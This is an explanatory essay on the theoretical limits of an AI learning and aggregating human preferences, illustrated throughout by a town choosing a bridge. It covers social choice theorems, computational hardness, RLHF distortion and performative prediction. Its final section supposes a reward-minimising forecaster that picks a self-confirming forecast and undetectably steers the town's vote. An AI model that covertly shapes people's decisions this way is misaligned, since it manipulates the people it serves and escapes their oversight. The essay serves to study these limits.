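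Climate statistics stay reliable only while the system keeps the same rules, or while someone knows how the rules are changing. Two features of complex systems on the book's list directly challenge this reliability, since such systems evolve and are non-ergodic. A non-ergodic process can be hard to predict even when it isn't chaotic. Suppose two people start a town, one in favour of the bridge and one against it. Each later arrival picks an earlier resident at random and permanently adopts that person's opinion. By the time the town has 1,000 people, the share in favour hardly moves, but it is as likely to have settled near 5 per cent as near 50. If everyone had tossed a coin instead, the share would have ended up between 45 and 55 per cent more than 99 times in 100. You could therefore watch one copying town for a century and learn almost nothing about where the next would settle.

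A collective preference probably has parts of all three kinds. The preference not to starve is like climate, because people would have it in almost any version of history. Which of the three bridge options leads the polls in a given month is more like weather. Customs, religions and ideas of what makes a good town may be closer to the copying town, in that they are stable once formed but could easily have been different. Experiments on social influence suggest this is true of some tastes. A machine can measure preferences of this last kind well today, but it will have difficulty predicting what they would become after a great upheaval, such as the arrival of a superintelligence.

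Simon distinguishes modelling one hurricane from modelling hurricanes in general. A general model can be good even if it can't predict exactly when and where a particular storm will land. He argues that a general model may be enough for building an intelligent machine, since the machine needn't be a copy of any particular person.

This answer works less well for collective preferences. There is only one humanity, so a machine would have to predict what our species in particular wants, rather than what a typical species like ours would want. An imprecise prediction can still be useful, just as a council can use a storm forecast to evacuate a riverbank without knowing exactly which square mile the storm will hit.

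*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review on Astral Codex Ten, suggests a more modest reading of the book, in which complexity doesn't prevent people from building intelligent machines but does rule out formal safety guarantees. This reading is more plausible, because a machine might estimate well what people want and still be unable to prove that they won't come to hate its plan.

### The argument from finiteness

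The opposite argument starts from the fact that people are finite. A group of people can read only so many words before they have to answer, and they can give only so many different answers. So in principle you could list every message they might receive, along with the advice they'd give in response. If they're partly unpredictable, you could list the odds of each answer instead. A machine that looked up its replies in this list would give the same advice as the group, however complex the brains and disagreements that produced it.

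The list would be far too long to store. If a message is 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are 10^2000 possible messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So the list shows that the group's advice is computable, but nobody could build a machine that way. The best evidence that something far smaller could produce the advice is that people already do, with brains weighing less than 1.5 kilograms each.

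In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complained that nobody had shown, even in principle, that people could control a superintelligent AI. A five-step argument that circulated on AI forums in 2024 is meant to prove a similar claim, that a superintelligence that acts as people want is at least possible.

1. Take the best outcome that any team of up to ten billion humans could bring about with roughly the resources Earth has now.
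2. Describe that team as a function, which turns what the team observes into what it does. Physics limits how much information a finite region of space can hold, so the function has finitely many inputs and outputs.
3. Write the function as a lookup table. A finite logic circuit can implement any table of this kind.
4. Let the circuit act on the world in the team's place. It does whatever the team would have done, so it gets the same result.
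5. Since a computer that achieves the best possible outcome deserves the name superintelligence, a superintelligence that does what people want is possible.

A related version of the argument doesn't need the table. Suppose that engineers can copy each person so well that no test using up to 10^35 calculations can distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's, even statistically. They replace the president of the United States first, and then everyone else, one at a time. If any replacement changed how the world turned out, that change would be a test that distinguished the copy from the person, which contradicts the assumption. A world run by copies should therefore turn out as well or as badly as one run by people.

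Many undetectable differences can add up to a large one. If replacing each of eight billion people with a copy changed the probability of some outcome by one in ten billion, the total change could reach 80 percentage points. To keep the total small, the copies would have to be far more accurate, or their errors would have to cancel out.

Readers of the lookup-table argument attacked its fifth step. One parodied it as supposing that we somehow achieve the best outcome, calling whatever did it a superintelligence, and concluding that a superintelligence can achieve the best outcome. The complaint is fair, because a lookup table does no reasoning and somebody would have to know all the right answers before filling it in. But this is mainly an objection to the word "superintelligence". If the point is only that some machine could give the same advice as a wise group of people, it doesn't matter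 whether the machine thinks.

Another reader raised a counting problem. If the world has N possible states, there are 2^N ways of sorting them into good and bad. That is far more than N, so some sortings could not be embodied as a machine by any possible state of the world. A function can therefore exist mathematically even if nothing could carry it out. This worry is weaker for advice that humans could actually give, because a group of humans is already a physical system that carries out the function.

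Critics also objected that people want life to go on well and to be free to change their minds, not for the world to reach some ideal state and stay there. The author replied that the argument works equally well for processes, which is true over a limited period. If each entry in the table depends on everything that has happened so far, a table for the next hundred years is vastly longer but still finite, though no finite table of this kind covers an unlimited future.

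### A predictor inside the world

A table on paper has no effect on anyone, but a real machine takes time to answer, uses electricity and gives off heat. People also know it's there. The ferry families might accept a compromise from their neighbours and reject the same words from a computer, so advice that would work from a human team could fail from a machine. The reply in defence of the 2024 argument was that a compact machine would give off less heat than a team of human advisers, but this doesn't address the possibility that the families would reject advice because it came from a machine.

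The physicist David Wolpert proved in 2008 that for any predictor inside the world it predicts, there is at least one question about that world it can't answer correctly, however much computing power it has. For example, suppose a device answers questions with yes or no, and a lamp attached to it lights up when it answers no and stays dark when it answers yes. If the device is asked whether the lamp will light, either answer will be wrong.

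Wolpert also showed that two devices can't each predict the other if people can choose the two devices' questions independently. Suppose someone asks device A what B will answer, and asks device B for the opposite of what A will answer. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they're different, so they can't both be right.

These results hold even in a world without chaos or chance. If two rival governments each had a superintelligence, at most one could reliably predict the other. But the theorems guarantee only that a device cannot answer some questions correctly, and the question about the lamp is contrived. If the council locks its forecast of the bridge vote in a safe, the forecast cannot affect the result, and this proof gives no reason to think it must be wrong. A published forecast is different because people who want to defy it can do so, as the lamp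 does.

A machine inside the world also has limited memory, so it can't store a complete description of a world that includes both itself and everything else. If society is computationally irreducible in its fine detail, the machine can't simulate all of that detail ahead of time and must rely on whatever coarse patterns exist.

### Advice about what humanity wants

The most important objection here is that people may have no coherent ranking of outcomes for a machine to follow. Yampolskiy quotes another AI researcher, Worley, who argues in formal terms that we might want an AI to share humanity's utility function, but that this function may be impossible to construct because humanity may not have consistent preferences.

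The 2024 argument's reply is that this isn't a problem with alignment, which only means passing on a preference that already exists. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves out the question of what humanity wants. A machine that perfectly reproduced the traders' advice would recommend the road bridge, and one that reproduced the ferry families' advice would recommend building nothing. Somebody would still have to decide which group to copy, or which voting rule to use if the machine copied the whole town.

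The argument from finiteness proves that if some group of people could work out what humanity wants in a limited time, then some machine could too, assuming that nothing in the brain is beyond computation. Human complexity alone therefore doesn't give people an advantage over every possible machine. The argument doesn't prove that any group of people could do it, or that anyone could find the right machine among all the possible ones.

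A more practical way to use people's finiteness would be to preserve their minds and consult them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how this could be done with whole-brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. A machine could then get advice on situations that nobody had foreseen, without a table of every possible message. But the stored minds would first have to learn about the new situation, and their conclusions might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments. If nobody let them learn, they would keep the outlook they had when they were copied. For example, copies of the town's 2026 voters, asked in 2046 about a second bridge, would still try to protect ferries that had stopped running years before.

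## Theorems on combining and learning preferences

Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about whether many people's rankings can be combined into one answer, how long that answer takes to compute, and how much anyone can learn about what people want from what they do and say.

### Majorities that go in circles

Three people, one from each of the town's groups, rank the options from best to worst. The trader's order is road bridge, footbridge, no bridge; the riverbank resident's is footbridge, no bridge, road bridge; and the ferryman's is no bridge, road bridge, footbridge. Two of the three prefer the road bridge to the footbridge, two prefer the footbridge to no bridge, and two prefer no bridge to the road bridge. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they are named after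 him.

The whole town has the same cycle, with majorities of 650, 750 and 600. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the council first votes between the two bridges, the result is no bridge, as before. If it starts with the footbridge against no bridge, the road bridge wins the second vote. If it starts with the road bridge against no bridge, the footbridge wins.

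Cycles don't always arise. Suppose the council is setting a toll, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every other amount. Large majorities also prevent cycles. As Madarasi (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, a cycle is impossible if more than two-thirds of voters agree on every pair of options. If more than two-thirds prefer A to B and more than two-thirds prefer B to C, then more than a third hold both views and therefore prefer A to C. That leaves fewer than two-thirds who could prefer C to A. So cycles don't arise where humanity is close to unanimous, as it presumably is about avoiding starvation.

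### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer use of rankings gets rid of the problem. He considered aggregation rules that accept any set of individual rankings and always produce a collective ranking without cycles. With three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
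- Independence: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks.

The points rule, for example, fails independence. The footbridge beat the road bridge under this rule by 1,100 points to 1,050. Suppose 100 traders come to prefer no bridge to a footbridge, but still like the road bridge best. The footbridge drops to 1,000 points and the road bridge wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which bridge is better.

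Arrow's proof relies on a cycle like the town's. Suppose the traders and the riverbank residents can together make the rule rank the footbridge above no bridge, against the wishes of the ferry families. If the rule also ranks the road bridge above no bridge, the traders have prevailed over everyone else. If it doesn't, it must rank the footbridge above the road bridge, and the riverbank residents have prevailed over everyone else. By independence, whichever group prevailed would win on the same pair of options whatever anyone thought about the others, and Arrow used unanimity to extend that group's power to every pair. The same argument can then be applied to the smaller group, and repeated until the group contains one person, who is a dictator.

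So a designer has to give up one of the conditions. Most voting rules give up independence, so the winner can depend on which losing options are on the list. A council choosing among three plans can tolerate this, but a superintelligence might think of millions of plans, and under such a rule it could change the winner by choosing which losing plans to include.

### Adding up strengths of preference

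Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they ignore how much people care. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard rules of rational choice, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then society's score for an outcome must be a weighted sum of individual scores. Amartya Sen added in 1970 that giving each person a numerical scale avoids Arrow's result only if the scales are comparable from one person to another.

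Suppose every group in the town gives its favourite option 10 and its least favourite 0. The traders give the footbridge 6, the riverbank residents give building no bridge 6, and the ferry families give the road bridge 2. The footbridge wins with 5,900 points, against 4,600 for building no bridge and 4,500 for the road bridge. But the ferry families could lose their living, so perhaps their points should count double. In that case, building no bridge wins with 7,100 points.

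The ferry families' behavior could not settle which calculation is right, because doubling all of a person's scores would not change any of her choices. A superintelligence might compare people's stress hormones or brain activity far better than any doctor could, but someone would still have to decide that those readings measure what matters and that equal readings deserve equal weight.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare different people's wellbeing. He worries more about theorems that hold even when everyone's wellbeing is a known number. These concern plans that change who will exist, as building a bridge might over a century. A machine that maximised total wellbeing would prefer 100,000 people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living,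 to 1,000 people at level 90. Starting with those 1,000 people, a machine that maximised average wellbeing would rather add one person in agony, at level minus 1,000, than a million people at level 80. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions of this sort.

Eckersley proposes letting the machine leave some comparisons undecided. He proves that it must leave at least two open in any such cycle, because a single open one would follow from the others. The machine could then ask people, wait, or look for a better plan, much as Yudkowsky wanted it to do where spread is high. That seems reasonable for questions about who should live in the far future, and it has little downside if most nearer questions don't involve such cycles.

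### People who foresee the count

The results so far assume that the machine knows everyone's true preferences, but voters sometimes have reason to hide them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

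Under the points rule, the traders' choice, the road bridge, is about to lose to the footbridge by 50 points. If 51 traders pretend to like the footbridge least, it falls to 1,049 points and the road bridge wins with 1,050. This is an example of feedforward.

Under some rules, nobody gains by lying. For example, the council could draw one ballot at random and adopt that ballot's first choice. But the town would then have a 25 per cent chance of getting no bridge and a 40 per cent chance of a road bridge, and a compromise that everyone ranked second would never win.

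A superintelligence might instead use the traders' shopping, travel and conversation to work out what they want. That makes lying harder, because faking a way of life is more trouble than faking a ballot, but people who know what the machine tracks still have an incentive to lie. However, the theorem only guarantees that profitable lies exist in some situations. Successful lying usually takes good information about how others will vote, and in a large electorate one person's lie rarely changes the result.

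### The cost of finding the best ranking

Even if everyone is honest and the town agrees on a rule, the rule may be slow to apply. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the collective ranking that disagrees least with the voters. To measure the disagreement, you count the voters who order each pair of options the opposite way from the ranking, then add up the counts.

| Ranking | Disagreements |
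|---|---|
| Road bridge, footbridge, no bridge | 1,200 |
| Footbridge, no bridge, road bridge | 1,300 |
| Footbridge, road bridge, no bridge | 1,500 |
| No bridge, road bridge, footbridge | 1,500 |
| Road bridge, no bridge, footbridge | 1,700 |
| No bridge, footbridge, road bridge | 1,800 |

The road bridge comes first because the best ranking overrides only the narrowest majority, the 600 who prefer no bridge to a road bridge. Kemeny's rule always puts an option first if it beats every other option head to head. According to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026), it is the only rule that combines this property with several other standard fairness properties.

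Three options can be ranked in only six ways, but ten can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways and twenty in about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion rankings a second would finish ten options in under four milliseconds and twenty in 77 years. A better algorithm doesn't have to check every ranking, because the best order for the options at the top doesn't depend on how the rest are ordered. It can store one best order for each possible set of top options. Twenty options have only about a million such sets, but 100 have about 10^30, far too many to store.

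No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's problem is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for all cases would therefore also make it possible to quickly solve thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

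The problem is NP-hard even with only three voters, as Peters (2026) proved in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. With two voters it is easy, because either voter's own ranking is a best one. The three-voter case had been open for 25 years. Peters had been asking AI models to tackle the five-voter case, with little success, until GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof in just under seven hours. It later found a proof for three voters in about four hours, which Peters simplified and had formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

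Madarasi independently proved the same result, even when every pair of options splits the three voters two to one. He also showed that finding just the top option belongs to a class of problems that researchers think is even harder. To solve such a problem quickly, a computer would need a device that could solve a batch of NP problems at once.

The mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, suggested another rule in 1876. It picks the option that needs the fewest swaps to beat every other option head to head, where each swap exchanges two neighbouring options on a single ballot. In the town, the road bridge needs 101 swaps, the footbridge 151 and no bridge 251, so the road bridge wins again. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that finding the winner under this rule is NP-hard too, and others later placed the problem in the same harder class as Kemeny's.

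The number of options makes the problem hard, so these theorems are less discouraging about humanity than they first appear. Once a computer has counted how many of eight billion people prefer each option in every pair, it can rank five options by comparing the 120 possible rankings. The amount of computation becomes a serious problem when someone asks for a ranking of everything that might happen.

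### Whether the hard cases matter

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects ways round worst-case hardness. It responds to the argument that complexity theory would keep AI weak, but much of it also applies to preferences. One of its examples is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, which is also NP-hard. Programs have solved it exactly for up to 85,900 cities, and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. A program can also use randomness, exploit special features of the data, run on better hardware, or solve an easier problem that serves the same purpose.

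Much of this works for Kemeny's rule. If a computer can divide 40 options into four blocks of ten, so that every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one, it can order each block separately. It then has to compare about 15 million rankings instead of 8 × 10^47. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) describes several methods of shrinking the problem in similar ways, because exact algorithms are impractical on large cases. Lv (2014) reports in *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* that an exact method was efficient on real-world rankings. You'd expect this when voters broadly agree. Madarasi shows that the answer is quick to compute when more than two-thirds of voters agree on every pair.

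Approximations are faster still. One simple method guarantees a ranking with at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. The even simpler Copeland method, which ranks options by how many others they beat, tends to do better in experiments, according to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*. In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed that a program can find a ranking within any chosen percentage of the minimum in manageable time, although the time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

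But a ranking that scores nearly as well as the best can have a different winner. A tour that is 8 per cent too long makes almost no difference to a driver. In the town, the second-best ranking has about 8 per cent more disagreements than the best, and it puts the footbridge first instead of the road bridge. Little is lost by Kemeny's own measure, which counts total disagreements, but the people who wanted the other bridge still lose out. Even the worst ranking has only 1.5 times the minimum number of disagreements, so a guarantee of at most five times the minimum rules out no ranking. The Copeland method doesn't help either, because each option beats exactly one other and they all tie.

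A political group might also flood a machine with rankings or options that create hard cases. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions a similar attack, in which someone feeds a popular sorting algorithm the data that makes it slow. Even if the machine found the right answer, other people might be unable to confirm it, and the losers might have to trust the machine. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, a 2021 paper, proved that checking whether a proposed ranking is a best one under the Kemeny rule is hard in the worst case.

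*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that how hard something is to compute matters philosophically as well as practically. Worst-case hardness also affects other topics here, including stable predictions and market equilibria. The LessWrong discussion *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* describes complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances". That seems about right for choices among a few options. However, none of the ways around hardness supplies a missing rule or missing data.

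### Telling wants from mistakes

To use any of these rules, a machine needs to know what people want. It might watch what they do, but people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't separate people's wants from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which scores what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and blunders. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

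The trader mentioned earlier said she would happily pay a toll but drives ten miles upstream to avoid one. These descriptions predict what she does equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid the toll | Sensibly |
| Nothing at all | Drives upstream regardless of her wants |
| To do whatever she happens to be doing | Takes the most rewarding action at each moment |
| To pay the toll | Reliably picks what she wants least |

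For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can perfectly predict what a person will do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help in this formal setting either, because her answer is more behaviour, and it might be mistaken or insincere.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the silly descriptions in the table are among the simplest, because a program can build them directly from her behaviour. A sensible description needs extra detail about her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what she'll pay for chocolate and why it sways her less over wine. A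 description that reverses both her wants and her planner is about as simple as the original, so choosing the simplest description doesn't distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

The proof about the silly descriptions assumes a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible ones are longer rests on an informal argument. The main lesson depends on neither. A machine has to start with what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions and often agree on them. If a man walks into a glass door, people assume he wanted to get through it.

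So a machine could learn a great deal once it had some of the assumptions people share, but people don't share all their assumptions. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and even one person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions. If the trader enjoys the long drive, one observer may call it a pleasure and another a waste of petrol. Greater intelligence would help a machine predict both observers, but not decide which one to believe.

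### How much people would have to communicate

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much information people and AIs would have to exchange before they agreed. His framework has M tasks, each with an objective that scores possible states of the world from 0 to 1, and N agents, some human and some AI. The agents start with different knowledge and beliefs, then exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε. The framework allows them to fail with a small probability δ.

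He proves that in some cases no method of communication can succeed with fewer than about M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. For the town's 1,000 people, ten objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, that is roughly 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, in total, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. For eight billion people, it is about 66 gigabytes per person.

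That is a lot of communication, but much of it comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a plain summary of his work, Nayebi notes that AIs often need to agree only with people, not with each other. He therefore considers the number of values a more serious bottleneck than the number of agents. If each person had to agree only with one central machine, the same formula would give a minimum of about 66 bits per person.

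The number of objectives, M, can grow much faster. Suppose every combination of the bridge's 300 yes-or-no details needs a separate objective. M is then about 2 × 10^90, and no physical machine could exchange that many bits. Cases like this are behind Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable, while agreement on a small set of values is not. In the summary, he explicitly applies this conclusion to coherent extrapolated volition. But if each detail can have its own objective, M is only 300, and the minimum communication for the whole town falls to about 250 megabytes. Tractability therefore depends largely on whether human values break down into parts, which the theorem leaves open.

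Nayebi also proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement with at most about M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states for a task. With ten objectives (M), 1,000 people (N), and ε and δ both at 0.01, the second term alone is 10^32. The gap between 66 million bits and 10^32 messages is too wide to give a useful estimate of how much communication a well-designed consultation would need. For some natural types of communication, he narrows the gap considerably.

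Agents with limited computing power do worse. He gives an example with two agents, one task and very loose tolerances, in which the agents must also look almost like perfect reasoners to an outsider. The estimated number of steps is about 10 raised to the power of 10^13, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. However, this figure is an upper bound for one particular procedure, and a better procedure might be far quicker.

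Nayebi's point about rare events is more worrying in practice. If agents learn about one another's expectations by sampling, they may need about a million samples to see a one-in-a-million situation once. A machine could therefore learn the town's views on traffic very well and still not know what people would want in a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. He advises designers to focus on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

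In the model, all the agents share one objective for each task and differ only in what they know and believe about it. A trader and a ferryman who had the same facts would therefore agree about the bridge. In reality, they may agree on every fact and still want different things, and then communication won't lead them to agree unless one of them changes what he wants.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

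AI companies already learn preferences from much simpler messages. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they show people pairs of chatbot answers and ask which is better. They fit one scoring model to everybody's choices and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far the resulting chatbot can fall short of what would be best for people on average.

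In this model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. When someone compares two answers whose utilities differ by d, the chance that she picks the one she likes more is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, someone whose utilities for the two answers are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Distortion* is the best possible average utility divided by the average a method achieves in its worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

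Suppose one plan has utility 1 for 20 per cent of the town's people and 0 for everyone else. Every other plan has utility 0 for that minority and 0.1 for the remaining 80 per cent. With β at 5, the minority almost always chooses its plan, while the majority chooses against it only about 62 per cent of the time, so every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50. The minority's plan has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but someone who asks each person a single question can't tell them apart, however many people there are.

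Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). This bound is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The loss grows with β because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how strongly they feel.

RLHF does worse than this minimum, with at least about twice the distortion for large β. Developers usually keep a trained model close to its original version, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if they choose the pairs badly. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue more broadly that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, stay tractable and resist manipulation all at once.

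*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. If the town's rankings are the data, the mixture is a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the road bridge, 20 per cent of the footbridge and 30 per cent of no bridge. A mixture can therefore handle a Condorcet cycle without any option having to be the best. That is fine for a chatbot, which answers millions of questions, but a town may not want to decide about its bridge by lottery.

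The simplest way to do better is to ask each person more questions. The desperate 20 per cent would keep choosing the same plan, and a method that tracked who gave each answer could detect this. The proof of the minimum for all methods doesn't cover this case, but it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

Another way is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method for this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It uses what a chatbot knows about its users to protect every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are low, which suggests that ordinary tastes can be much easier to serve than the theorems' worst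 cases.

Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the old minimum still applies if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences. But where most of a group share a favourite, distortion for that group can approach 1. In one of their examples, half the users want one answer and half want another. Giving everybody the same answer achieves an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite achieves 1. The town's cafés could do the same with coffee, but this wouldn't work for the bridge, because the town can't both build it for the traders and leave the river empty for the ferry families.

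## Predictions that change what they predict

The theorems about combining preferences assume that people's wants stay fixed while someone measures them. But a machine that announces what people want, or acts on it, may change what they want. Social scientists worried about this long before computers could make such predictions.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the replies of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, explains his reason. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it, and their actions change the outcome. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a prediction that sugar will run out can affect what happens, because it sends people to the shops. Morgenstern thought this difficulty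 affected all predictions about society.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote a reply about prices, and Herbert Simon (not the Simon who reviewed Landgrebe and Smith) wrote one about election forecasts. All three accepted that publishing a forecast can change the result. They proved that some forecast would still come true after people reacted to it if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

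Suppose half of the riverside town would support the road bridge if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that support attracts more support, so that when a pollster publishes a forecast p, actual support becomes 0.44 + 0.2p. If she publishes 50 per cent, support rises to 54 per cent. If she publishes 54 per cent, it rises to 54.8 per cent. But if she publishes 55 per cent, support is 0.44 + 0.11, or 55 per cent. That forecast is a *fixed point*, a prediction that comes true once people have reacted to it.

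A graph shows why at least one forecast must match its result if the reaction is continuous. The published forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting support runs up the side, both from 0 to 100 per cent. On the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, the result equals the forecast. A continuous reaction is a line you can draw from the left edge to the right edge without lifting your pencil. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. For several forecasts that affect one another, a result in topology called Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one set of forecasts matches its results.

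The proof works whether people follow the crowd or go against it. If the townspeople prefer the underdog, so that support is 0.77 − 0.4p, a forecast of 55 per cent is again self-confirming. Real voters may move in either direction after seeing a poll. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, notes that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

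Three decades later, Grunberg still held that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle (*Predictability and Reflexivity*, 1986). But Jordan had already found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that for markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an economy that is otherwise well behaved.

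Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that in practice the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how many will believe her. If only half the town believes the pollster and the rest ignore her, support becomes 0.47 + 0.1p, and the self-confirming figure is about 52.2 per cent. If she wrongly assumes that everyone believes her and publishes 55 per cent, support will be 52.5 per cent.

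She could get round this by publishing a new forecast each week, using the latest level of support. Starting from 50 per cent, with everyone believing her, she would publish 54, then 54.8, then 54.96, without knowing the formula. Palacio-Vera's model also lets people learn from mistakes. Its "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid roads they expect to be busy. Its "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like customers who join a run on a bank. If a significant share are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her completely, her public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, because publishing it causes the result.

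### When the reaction jumps

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid. Officials impose social distancing if the published probability of an outbreak is above 50 per cent. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. If the forecaster publishes any number above 50 per cent, there is no outbreak, so she should have published zero. If she publishes 50 per cent or less, there is an outbreak, so she should have published 100. No forecaster, however intelligent, can publish a correct probability in this case.

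Jumps like this matter less when many people react separately. Suppose each of the town's 1,000 voters changes sides at a different published figure. Each voter moves the result by only a tenth of a percentage point, so some forecast must come true to within a tenth of a point. Jumps cause more trouble when everybody reacts to the same threshold, such as whether the forecast shows a majority, or when one authority decides for everyone, as the officials do in the Covid example. A superintelligence that acted on its own forecasts would be such an authority, and unless it chose its rules for acting carefully, it could make those forecasts impossible to get right.

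### When several forecasts would come true

Now suppose most people in the town want to be on the winning side. If the published forecast is 35 per cent or less, only the bridge's firm supporters, 20 per cent of the town, back it. Between 35 and 65 per cent, each extra point in the forecast adds two points of support. Above 65 per cent, support stays at 80 per cent, because the remaining 20 per cent will never accept the bridge. On the graph, this reaction is roughly S-shaped and crosses the diagonal at 20, 50 and 80 per cent.

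The pollster again publishes a new forecast every week, using the support that her last one produced.

| Week | First forecast 49 per cent | First forecast 51 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 51 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 42 | 58 |
| 5 | 34 | 66 |
| 6 | 20 | 80 |

A forecast of exactly 50 per cent would come true, but even the smallest error would grow until support reached 20 or 80 per cent. A forecaster who understood the town could publish whichever of those two figures she preferred. Either would come true, and nobody could tell from her perfect record that she had decided the vote. An AI might face the same choice if it looked for a forecast of human values that allowed for its own influence, as a way to escape the recursion Yudkowsky noticed.

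When more than one forecast would confirm itself, the forecaster's choice may depend on how its designers reward it. Suppose that 50 per cent and 90 per cent are both self-confirming probabilities that the council will approve the bridge. If the designers penalise the forecaster by its squared error, its expected penalty is 0.25 for publishing 50 per cent and 0.09 for publishing 90 per cent. A machine that minimised the penalty would publish 90 per cent and push the council towards approval, even though nobody had asked it to influence the decision.

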